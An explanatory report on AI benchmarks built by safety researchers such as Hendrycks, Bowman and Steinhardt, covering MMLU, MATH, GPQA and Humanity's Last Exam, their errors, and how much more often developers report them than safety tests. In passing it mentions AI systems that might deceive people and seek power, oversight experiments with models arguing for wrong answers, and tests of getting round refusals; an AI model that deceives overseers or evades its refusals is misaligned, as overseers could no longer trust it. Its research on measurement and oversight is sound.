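# Why AI developers adopted safety researchers' capability benchmarks more widely than their safety tools

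## What are capability and safety benchmarks, and who made them?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. Much of the field's output consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks measure safety, while others, called capability benchmarks, measure how much a model knows and how well it reasons. Several of the best-known capability benchmarks were made by people whose stated aim was to make AI safer.

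An AI benchmark is a combination of test datasets and metrics that a research community shares to compare models, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 papers on the shortcomings of benchmarks. Each item in a dataset typically pairs an input with the desired output. The metric usually turns the model's answers into a single number.

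An invented knowledge question might be "Which organ produces insulin? (A) the liver, (B) the pancreas, (C) the spleen, (D) the kidneys." A program sends the question to the model and compares the letter it returns with the answer key, which lists B, so no person has to judge the answer. The score is the share of correct answers, so a model that gets 870 of 1,000 such questions right scores 87%, while random guessing would score about 25%.

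An invented request that a model should refuse might run: "Write a text message, posing as a bank, that will get my elderly neighbour to send me her PIN." The reply can't be checked against a lettered answer, so a human rater or a second AI model with written grading instructions has to decide whether it amounts to a refusal. The score is the share of such requests that the model refuses. A higher score is safer up to a point, but a model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless. A careful designer therefore adds similar but harmless requests, such as one for a message reminding the neighbour never to share her PIN, and counts refusals of those as errors. People also disagree about where a model should stop helping, whereas nobody disputes where insulin comes from. Eriksson and colleagues describe an analysis of four fairness benchmarks whose makers had left terms such as "stereotypes"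 and "offensive language" unspecified, so it was unclear what the scores measured.

The insulin question would belong in a capability benchmark, which measures what a model knows or can do. Standard examples are MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and MATH (competition mathematics). The PIN request would belong in a safety benchmark, which is meant to measure a property that reduces harm, such as honesty or the refusal of dangerous requests. Benchmarks are sorted here by what their scores measure, regardless of who wrote them or why, but the distinction is not always clear-cut. Eriksson and colleagues, summarising a 2024 study of safety benchmarks, include GPQA in a list of "widely used safety benchmarks", although it consists of very hard science questions. Its makers intended it for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Its score still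 measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, so GPQA is a capability benchmark.

### Climbing, diagnosing and wearing out

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between hill-climbing benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to raise, and diagnostic benchmarks, which test whether a model has reached some level of ability. Dan Hendrycks, one of the main researchers in this story, describes a diagnostic benchmark in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Virology PhD students from Harvard and MIT photographed their benches and petri dishes, explained what they were trying to do, and asked an AI model what to do next. A high score on that test is a warning that the model could coach an amateur through work with dangerous viruses, so developers are not meant to train models to do better on it. But the distinction depends on how a benchmark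 is used, and a diagnostic benchmark can become a hill-climbing one, with the same questions, once developers start to compete on it.

A benchmark score is meaningful only if the model hasn't seen the answers, so researchers train a model on one set of examples, the training set, and grade it on another, the test set. Benchmark makers used to supply both. Samuel Bowman, now a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, built one of the large early language benchmarks, SNLI, as a doctoral student at Stanford. It tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Bowman told his former adviser, the linguist Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode* that neural networks at that time had to learn the task from scratch and the existing datasets were far too small, so he paid crowdworkers to help produce about 500,000 pairs of sentences. For the successor,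 MultiNLI, his team kept the test answers private and limited each entrant to about two attempts a day.

Large language models made most of that training material unnecessary because they already learn a great deal of general knowledge from the text developers train them on. Bowman pointed out that most tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection from 2022, have no training examples at all. Many recent benchmarks are also little more than a test set, which a developer can download and run on a finished model. MATH is a partial exception, because its makers also released training problems with worked solutions.

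The same change made it harder to keep the test set hidden. Popular benchmarks circulate on the internet, where developers gather training text, so benchmark questions or answers easily end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination. Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added after that date, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. Developers seldom help outsiders check for contamination. Eriksson and colleagues cite an October 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

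A benchmark can also stop being useful because models really get better at its tasks. It is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. This happened quickly to GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that Bowman and colleagues released in 2018. Potts and many of his colleagues thought that GLUE would prove too hard. One task, a set of pronoun puzzles, looked so hopeless that the team behind BERT, a Google language model, left it out and said so in a footnote. Soon afterwards, better-trained versions of much the same kind of system began to solve the puzzles. Bowman's group released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, but progress on it was even faster, according to Potts.

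### Tests and methods

In this report, a safety tool is anything made for safety that a developer could adopt. It can be a test or a method, and a developer has to do very different things to adopt each.

A developer only has to run a benchmark, and running it doesn't change the model. Eriksson and colleagues note that people tend to see benchmarks as cheap and quick, and that developers may run them regularly while building a model.

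A method changes how a developer trains or deploys a model, and Hendrycks has worked on several. One is circuit breakers, in which researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to harmful content, then make the model break off whenever those patterns appear. This takes an extra round of training that builds refusal more deeply into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks* explains. Another is tamper-resistant training, which tries to make it difficult for users to take a model that anyone can download and train it further until it stops refusing.

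To adopt either one, a developer has to alter the product, check that the model has not become worse at something customers pay for, and answer for the result. That is a much bigger request than "please run these questions". So it would be unfair to set the uptake of MMLU against the uptake of circuit breakers and conclude that developers do not care about safety. Comparing MMLU with a safety benchmark is fairer, since a developer can run either without changing the model. (Hill-climbing blurs the line somewhat. A developer who trains a model in order to raise a benchmark score has let the test change the model after all.)

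### The researchers

Three academics and the groups around them account for most of the benchmarks at issue.

Dan Hendrycks received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. He has named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* among the influences that turned him towards AI safety. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he nonetheless wrote his first paper on capabilities, to show he could do ordinary machine learning research before he moved on to safety. The paper introduced GELU, a small formula that artificial neurons apply to their inputs, and many leading language models have used it. In 2022 he and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco that does research, trains newcomers to the field and argues for regulation. In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics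 and nuclear war, and more than 500 prominent academics and industry figures signed it, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. Hendrycks also advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a salary of one dollar a year. He told TIME that he considered competitive pressure the largest risk factor, though many of the scores on which AI companies compete come from his own tests.

Jacob Steinhardt was one of Hendrycks's two doctoral advisers, with Dawn Song, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks*. He had worked on safety for longer than Hendrycks had. He took his doctorate at Stanford, spent time at OpenAI, and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's first practical research agendas. He works on safety because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he expects that AI may automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the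 coming decades. He thinks a good outcome depends on better tools for understanding and aligning AI systems, a community ready to act, and better forecasts of what AI will be able to do. By 2021 he was also "really obsessed" with measurement, according to Imbue's podcast interview *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*. He now also heads Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds public tools for examining AI systems.

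Samuel Bowman became known for benchmarks of language understanding well before he worked on safety. He trained in linguistics at Stanford and moved to New York University in 2016. In 2022 he founded the NYU Alignment Research Group ("alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers want) and explained why on the NYU website. He wrote that models had matched human scores on most of the language benchmarks the field had taken seriously in 2018 or 2019, and that much of the progress was accidental. For example, GPT-3 turned out to be good at step-by-step reasoning, though nobody had designed it for that. If this went on, he argued, people might build systems with human-level abilities that nobody could properly inspect, and such systems might come to deceive people and seek power. Bowman later moved to Anthropic, where he works on safety, and is on long-term leave from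 the university.

Hendrycks, Bowman and Steinhardt are loosely connected. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much early safety research, gave Hendrycks a fellowship and helped fund Bowman's group, and Steinhardt spent part of a gap year at the foundation. When Bowman announced his group, he recommended Steinhardt's laboratory to readers who wanted a job in the field. All three worked with many co-authors, and students often did the largest share of the work. David Rein, for instance, led GPQA.

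| Who | Capability benchmarks | Safety benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and Steinhardt, with colleagues | MMLU, MATH, APPS | ETHICS |
| Hendrycks, with other colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | ImageNet-C, MACHIAVELLI |
| Bowman, with colleagues | SNLI, MultiNLI, GLUE, SuperGLUE, GPQA | BBQ |

ImageNet-C tests whether image-recognition systems still work when a picture is blurred or noisy. Hendrycks treats this as a safety problem, though others might call it only a reliability problem. Bowman made his first four benchmarks before he turned to safety, so GPQA is the only one of his capability tests that counts as a safety researcher's work.

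AI developers have widely reported results on safety researchers' capability benchmarks but have made only limited and uneven use of their safety benchmarks and methods. The same people often made both, so it is hard to explain the difference by their standing in the field.

"Uptake" means a developer's use of a benchmark or method, but outsiders see only the use that the developer reports. Much of that reporting is in the system card (some companies say "model card"), the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. A company may run a safety benchmark every week without publishing the score, or use a published method in training without telling anyone. A published score is evidence that somebody ran the test, but the system card may well leave unclear whether a bad result would have delayed the launch.

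## Why did safety researchers build tests of general ability?

Safety researchers said at the time that they built these tests mostly because models had nearly solved the older ones, a reason any machine learning researcher might have given. The MMLU paper has a few sentences about safety, the MATH paper has none, and the paper on Humanity's Last Exam expresses a hope that good measurements will help policymakers. GPQA is the exception. Its makers needed very hard questions for a safety experiment, and developers only later started using it to measure capability.

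### MMLU (2020)

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) argued that existing benchmarks were missing something. Models had matched people on Bowman's benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release, but they were still well below people at understanding language in general. Developers were also training models on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, and no benchmark covered most of what a model might have learned from them.

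The team gave models the kind of exams that people take. Undergraduate and graduate students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. The difficulty came from the exams themselves, because the team didn't remove questions that models could already answer.

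To score a model, a program shows it up to five solved questions from a subject and then a new one, ending with the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the program counts the most probable letter as its answer. The score is the share of correct answers. Hendrycks and colleagues presented the lack of a large set of practice questions as a deliberate change of method. They argued that people learn law mainly by reading and listening, and that fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam were available, so a model would have to learn the subject from the general text it was trained on.

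The questions came from free online sources, so there was an obvious risk that models had already seen them in training. If GPT-3 had memorised the questions, it would have done better in subjects where it could predict their wording more easily. Hendrycks and colleagues checked and found that it did not. They also promised to publish a list of their sources so that later developers could keep the questions out of their training data.

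Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The largest scored 43.9% overall, with results ranging from 26% on college chemistry to 69% on US foreign policy. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. The team estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using the results of top exam candidates where it had them and educated guesses where it didn't.

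The main reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave for testing so many subjects was that a broad test would expose a model's blind spots. Two of these were law and morality, which they connected to safety. Some of the moral questions came from ETHICS, the group's own safety benchmark, and models answered them about as well as chance. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that future systems would need high scores on these subjects to be aligned with human values, and that a model acting in the open world would have to understand rules in order to follow them. However, a model that can predict what people disapprove of may still do it. The safety argument is a reason to test Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, the two subjects they named, but it does little to explain the questions on marketing, astronomy or prehistory.

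By early 2025 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, above the estimated score for experts. Some of the points they still missed were due to faulty questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al.) estimated from a re-checked sample that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that scores 93% may be little better than one that scores 91%. Other researchers had already made a harder version, MMLU-Pro, with up to ten answer choices instead of four.

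### MATH (2021)

Six months after MMLU, much of the same team published a second benchmark. MMLU had only a few hundred mathematics questions, all multiple choice. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wanted to test problem solving, by which they meant choosing a promising approach from many and chaining several steps together. Existing mathematics tests for language models mostly required routine calculation, which models could already do.

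"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced a test of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, sorted into seven subjects and graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. One of the easier problems gives Tom a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and asks how many different pairs he could pick. The answer is seven, made up of one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. The model writes its final answer inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the official answer, ignoring differences of form such as 0.5 and 1/2. There is no partial credit, and nobody reads the working. The paper reports that models sometimes reached the right answer through a wrong explanation, which this method marks as correct.

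They also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 (90%), missing two because of arithmetic errors. The models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that the team had first trained on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but didn't have that training, got 5.2%. When the team had their best model write out its steps before answering, its score fell to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong.

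The paper forecast that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, far more than GPT-3, which had fewer than 10<sup>12</sup>. The published scores show where this number comes from. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, so a 15-fold increase in size raised the score by 1.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which gives roughly 10<sup>35</sup> parameters.

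Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that solving MATH would take more than larger models, and that the field needed "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". So they designed MATH from the start as a hill-climbing benchmark. They supplied 7,500 of the problems for training, with worked solutions, along with 23 gigabytes of separate exercises. They wrote that solving the benchmark would have "profound practical and intellectual significance", and the only harm they raised was cheating on homework. None of these reasons is specific to safety researchers. If anything, inviting others to invent better methods for machine reasoning is what one would expect from someone who wants more capable AI.

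The problems stayed difficult for about three years. Hendrycks recalled that the best model had scored under 10% when the benchmark was released and that few people predicted scores above 90% so soon (quoted in Adaline, 2025). The forecast of 10<sup>35</sup> parameters now looks far too high, but it applied only if methods stayed as they were in 2021, and they changed. Letting a model write out its steps, which had made GPT-2 less accurate, became a standard way to make models better at mathematics.

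### GPQA (2023)

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues in Bowman's group at New York University created *GPQA* (2023) while working on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check an AI system's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. A typical experiment gives a clever non-expert a hard question and help from an AI model that may be wrong. In one version, two models argue for different answers and the non-expert picks one. If non-experts reach the right answer much more often with this help than alone, the method shows some promise.

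The experiment needs questions whose correct answers someone knows but a non-expert can't find by searching the web. Questions rarely meet both requirements. The researchers need a known answer to tell whether the non-expert was misled, and a non-expert who could find the answer online wouldn't need the method.

Rein and colleagues therefore hired people with doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or working towards them, to write four-option questions in their own specialities. A second expert in the same field tried each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and another expert tried the revised version. Then three skilled people from other fields tried the question with full access to the web. Writers earned bonuses when fellow experts got their question right and outsiders got it wrong. The main set has 448 questions. Developers usually report results on a stricter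 selection called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

On the main set, the experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The outsiders scored 34%, despite averaging over half an hour per question. Random guessing would give 25%, and GPT-4 got 39%. These results suited an oversight experiment very well because there was a wide gap between what experts knew and what a determined outsider could find out, and researchers could judge a method by how much of that gap it closed.

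The same properties made GPQA attractive to developers who had no interest in oversight. It was difficult, experts had vetted the answers, and a program could mark it in minutes. Developers can report a score using only the questions, leaving out the human supervisor who makes the experiment relevant to safety. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on the Diamond questions. The result was good publicity for o1, but it was a problem for oversight research because a non-expert whose assistant is nearly always right can accept its answers without checking them. Researchers can still instruct a model to argue for a wrong answer, but then they are studying staged deception rather than the model's own mistakes.

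In January 2026, even the Center for AI Safety counted GPQA among the "popular capability benchmarks" that models had saturated. It did so in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper.

### Humanity's Last Exam (2025)

As MMLU, MATH and GPQA became too easy for AI models, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety partnered with Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be the last broad academic test with short, checkable answers that anyone would need. Hendrycks shared senior authorship with Summer Yue and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI.

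Humanity's Last Exam sought new questions from experts everywhere instead of collecting existing ones. It offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000, and co-authorship to anyone whose question was accepted. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, according to recent research on medieval Hebrew pronunciation. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. About 14% include an image. The rules banned content related to weapons of mass destruction.

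A question could enter the exam only if the leading models failed it. The submission site tested each one on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no image. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers and organisers cut these to about 6,000, from which they chose the public questions and a private set. The private set lets them check whether a developer has tuned a model to the public questions.

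The judges rejected some questions even though the models got them wrong. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), a contributor describes finding that models failed to calculate hyperfactorials, a kind of repeated multiplication, even for fairly low numbers. The judges rejected the question as too simple. They also rejected trick questions and anything that ordinary people could easily answer, whether or not AI could. The exam therefore samples academic expertise that models lacked in late 2024 and leaves out the odd gaps in their everyday competence.

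A second AI model, o3-mini, grades each answer against the official one, allowing for differences in form. Phan and colleagues also asked models how confident they were, and the models were confidently wrong most of the time. In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%.

Those scores partly reflect how the questions were filtered, although they were reported around the world as a measure of how far AI was from human experts. If organisers remove every question a model can answer, that model will score close to zero whatever its ability, and any points it does get will mostly come from luck on a second try. Phan and colleagues acknowledged this and warned against reading anything into small changes near zero. Scores from models that weren't used in the filtering are a fairer measure. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and on the questions without images DeepSeek-R1 scored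 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%. So the questions were also hard for models of that generation that hadn't been used to choose them.

Phan and colleagues said they made it mainly because of saturation. Tests on which every leading model scored over 90% could no longer measure progress properly. They added that a common measure would help scientists and policymakers discuss where AI was heading, what risks it might pose and what rules it might need. This is a safety argument of a kind, and it fits the work of Hendrycks's organisation, but it would support almost any accurate benchmark. It doesn't explain why they tested knowledge of hummingbird tendons rather than, say, the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

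### The wrong answers

Filtering against models tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong. Nearly every model will get such a question wrong, since a model can match the official answer only by making the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of those 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. Almost all of these 2,100 questions would get through the filter, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The prize money made the problem worse because it rewarded people for whatever the models got wrong.

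Reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, as it usually would for a question at the edge of a research field.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used AI searches and checks by human experts to reach this figure. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

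Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% depends on how disagreements are settled. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let the question's author reply to objections. They calculated that their figure would have risen to 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to reject a question. They also pointed out that some answers rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. That is a fair reply to FutureHouse but a weak defence of the exam, because an answer that only its author can vouch for is a poor basis for marking anybody else wrong.

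The organisers estimated a dispute rate of 15.4% for the exam as a whole, even after two rounds of auditing and removals. After the release, they had paid outsiders to report errors, hired students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a survey from April 2025, still gives the exam's size as 3,000 questions, but it now has 2,500. The organisers have also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep correcting and extending.

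The most thorough outside check came from the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and so has its own scores at stake. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions, with AI models attempting each one eight times to help spot suspicious answers. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. One repaired question concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The official answer was slightly less than always, because different computing routines on the same kind of chip can give slightly different numbers, although in theory the second model would accept every draft.

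The 1,143 questions include some where Zhai and colleagues repaired only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which has no effect on a model's score. The scores allow a better estimate of how many answers were wrong. Models gained between 30 and 40 percentage points on the questions where they had changed the problem or the answer, and about a quarter as much over the whole text-only exam. If the models' results on the other questions stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the questions had needed a change that affected marking. That is well above the 15.4% that the exam's makers estimated, though some of the changes will have fixed an unclear problem rather than a wrong answer.

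| Model | Score on the original exam | Score after corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Zhai and colleagues measured all of these on the questions without images. The corrections raised every score by roughly 8 to 12 points but left the models in the same order. So a developer who used the exam to show that its model beat a rival's was on fairly solid ground. Anyone who used it to say how far AI still was from human experts was not, because the errors made models look worse than they were. (The use of AI models to find suspicious answers may have tilted the corrections somewhat in the models' favour, although human experts made the final decisions.)

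### From last exam to legacy test

Scores on the original exam rose quickly. The best result listed in Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, was 8.8% in the 2025 edition and 38.3% in the 2026 edition. In between, GPT-5 scored 25.3%. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, fell well short of 50% on the original questions but came close on the corrected ones, so faulty questions may have made the forecast look less accurate than it was. Today's models are several releases newer than those tested in early 2026.

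Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, argue that the rise in scores shows only that models have got better at this kind of question, since developers optimise for leaderboards much as students cram. Any public test carries this risk, and the private questions exist to detect it. But cramming can't fully explain the rise, because a model that had memorised the public answers would have reproduced the wrong ones too. Instead, the scores of the models in the table jumped when experts corrected the errors.

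All four tests have since stopped being leading benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, now lists Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH) as legacy evaluations. The firm's main index keeps only HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions selected from Humanity's Last Exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index, and most of the rest comes from longer tasks, such as changing the code of real software projects or automating office work. Outside the index, the firm still uses a translated relative of MMLU to test models in other languages.

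### Reasons given afterwards

The researchers' later accounts of their motives do not always match their papers. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that he had been "focusing on AI safety research" ever since his first paper, on GELU. By that account, MMLU and MATH were safety research, but he and his co-authors barely presented MMLU that way and did not present MATH that way at all.

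He may be remembering his intentions correctly. Leaving a motive out of a paper doesn't prove that nobody had it, and a machine learning conference in 2021 was not an obvious place to explain that one was measuring mathematical ability because AI might become dangerous. Steinhardt's wish for better forecasts of what AI will be able to do would also be a good safety reason for building both benchmarks. But forecasting requires measuring progress, not supplying training problems and urging the field to find better methods, as the MATH paper did.

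Hendrycks gave a more mundane origin for Humanity's Last Exam. He told *The New York Times* in January 2025 that the idea came from a conversation with xAI's Elon Musk, who had looked at MMLU's questions, thought they were undergraduate level and wanted something fit for a world-class expert. A developer who wants a harder test and a safety researcher who wants an accurate one can want the same test, which is partly why their motives are hard to tell apart.

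The exam's stated purpose has also changed. The 2025 paper presented it as the final test of its kind. In the *Nature* version a year later, the organisers dropped that claim and mostly replaced the dramatic name with the initials HLE. They also added the aim of hastening the move to benchmarks of more open-ended abilities by pushing short-answer tests to their limit. A Texas A&M (2026) story for the general public described the exam more reassuringly, as showing how much knowledge "remains uniquely human".

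## How large is the gap in what developers report?

Developers publish far more results on capability benchmarks than on safety benchmarks. The best available count comes from *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It covers seven well-known models, each from a different developer, and counts published results on nine capability benchmarks and nine tests of responsible AI, a term that includes fairness and truthfulness as well as safety. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results (57%) and 5 of the 63 possible responsible AI results (8%).

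| Model (developer) | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Safety benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large (Mistral) | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |

The gap exists even among the companies that report the most capability results, so it can't be explained by some companies publishing few benchmark results of any kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together published 24 of their 27 possible capability results (89%) but only 4 of their 27 possible safety results (15%). The other four companies published 12 of 36 capability results (33%) and 1 of 36 safety results (3%).

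Grok 4.1's zeros on both lists are weak evidence about xAI, which may have published scores somewhere other than the launch announcement. Leaving Grok out hardly changes the comparison, giving 67% for capability and 9% for safety.

### The same makers on both lists

Hendrycks, Bowman and their colleagues made three of the nine tests on each list.

| Made by | Capability benchmarks | Safety benchmarks |
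| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks or Bowman, with colleagues | MMLU (including its successors), GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam | BBQ, HarmBench, WMDP |
| Other academics and nonprofits | SWE-bench Verified, MMMU, ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath | StrongREJECT, Cybench, Toxic WildChat |
| AI companies | τ²-bench | SimpleQA, MakeMePay, MakeMeSay |
| Organisers of a school mathematics contest | AIME 2025 | none |

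The comparison covers seven models and two sets of three tests: MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam for capability, and BBQ, HarmBench and WMDP for safety. Each set has 21 possible results, and the totals alone show a gap. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each lack only one capability result, so each must have scores on at least two of the three capability tests, which makes at least 6 of the 21. Developers reported only five safety results in all, and one of them is GPT-5.2's score on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to attempts to get round a model's refusals. That leaves at most 4 of the 21 for the three safety tests.

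The real gap is almost certainly wider than six to four. Stanford HAI lists MMLU and GPQA among the tests that almost all leading developers report. If six of the seven developers reported both, that would make 12 results, not counting Humanity's Last Exam.

StrongREJECT also came from Berkeley academics who work on AI safety. If it were counted with the others, developers would have reported at most 5 of 28 possible results (18%) for these researchers' safety tests, still well below the figure of at least 29% for the three capability tests.

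The capability list leaves out these researchers' MATH and APPS (a programming test), and the safety list leaves out their ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI.

Developers reported few results across the whole safety list, not only for the tests by Hendrycks, Bowman and their colleagues. OpenAI made SimpleQA, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay but reported none of them for GPT-5.2, whose only result on the list is for StrongREJECT. It would be hard to attribute that to suspicion of outsiders or academics.

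### Were the capability tests ever near-universal?

Describing developers' reporting of these capability tests as near-universal is too strong for the group as a whole. Stanford HAI gives four examples of capability benchmarks that almost all frontier developers report: MMLU, GPQA, AIME and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. But at most four of the seven companies can have reported all four, because Meta and Mistral reported only three capability benchmarks each and xAI reported none.

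AIME 2025, a contest for American high school students, has replaced MATH on the list. The contest's organisers write new problems every year, so developers get a different mathematics test each time without anyone in AI having to make one.

MMLU remains in use partly through later versions. The institute gave a model credit for any of three tests: the original MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, or MMMLU, a translated version. Other people made the last two, using much of the original's design and many of its questions. A result on any of the three therefore shows that developers still use the kind of test Hendrycks and his colleagues introduced, though not necessarily their own questions. For GPQA, the institute likewise counted either the full test or its Diamond selection.

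Developers reported these tests widely, but used each for only a few years before moving on to something harder, so "widely reported in turn" would be more accurate than "near-universal".

The 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index noted the gap between capability and safety reporting, and Stanford HAI found that it persists. The gap runs in the same direction in all three editions, but comparing them doesn't show whether it has grown or shrunk, because the safety tests have changed. Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, both came out after the 2024 edition, so developers could hardly have reported them in time for that year's count.

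### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in late 2026

The models in the Stanford count are now about a year old or more. Anthropic and OpenAI have since started reporting the capability tests on the list less often. As a result, Anthropic now reports safety researchers' capability tests only slightly more often than their safety tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has a summary table of capability results and a detailed list of contents. These include Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, which are among the nine capability benchmarks in the Stanford count, and GMMLU, a multilingual relative of MMLU. Neither the table nor the headings mention GPQA, MATH or the original MMLU. Claude Opus 4.5 had a result on SWE-bench Verified or a similar test, while Fable 5.1 has results on newer tests such as SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

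Anthropic still takes Humanity's Last Exam seriously. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, and the appendix contains a blocklist for the exam, presumably to keep the model from looking up the answers online.

The card also has sections on BBQ, the test of social bias from Bowman's group, and MASK, a test of honesty from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its headings therefore include four tests from safety researchers: two of capability, if GMMLU counts as theirs, and two of safety. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported eight of the nine capability benchmarks on the Stanford list. The counts are now equal mostly because the capability tests became too easy for newer models.

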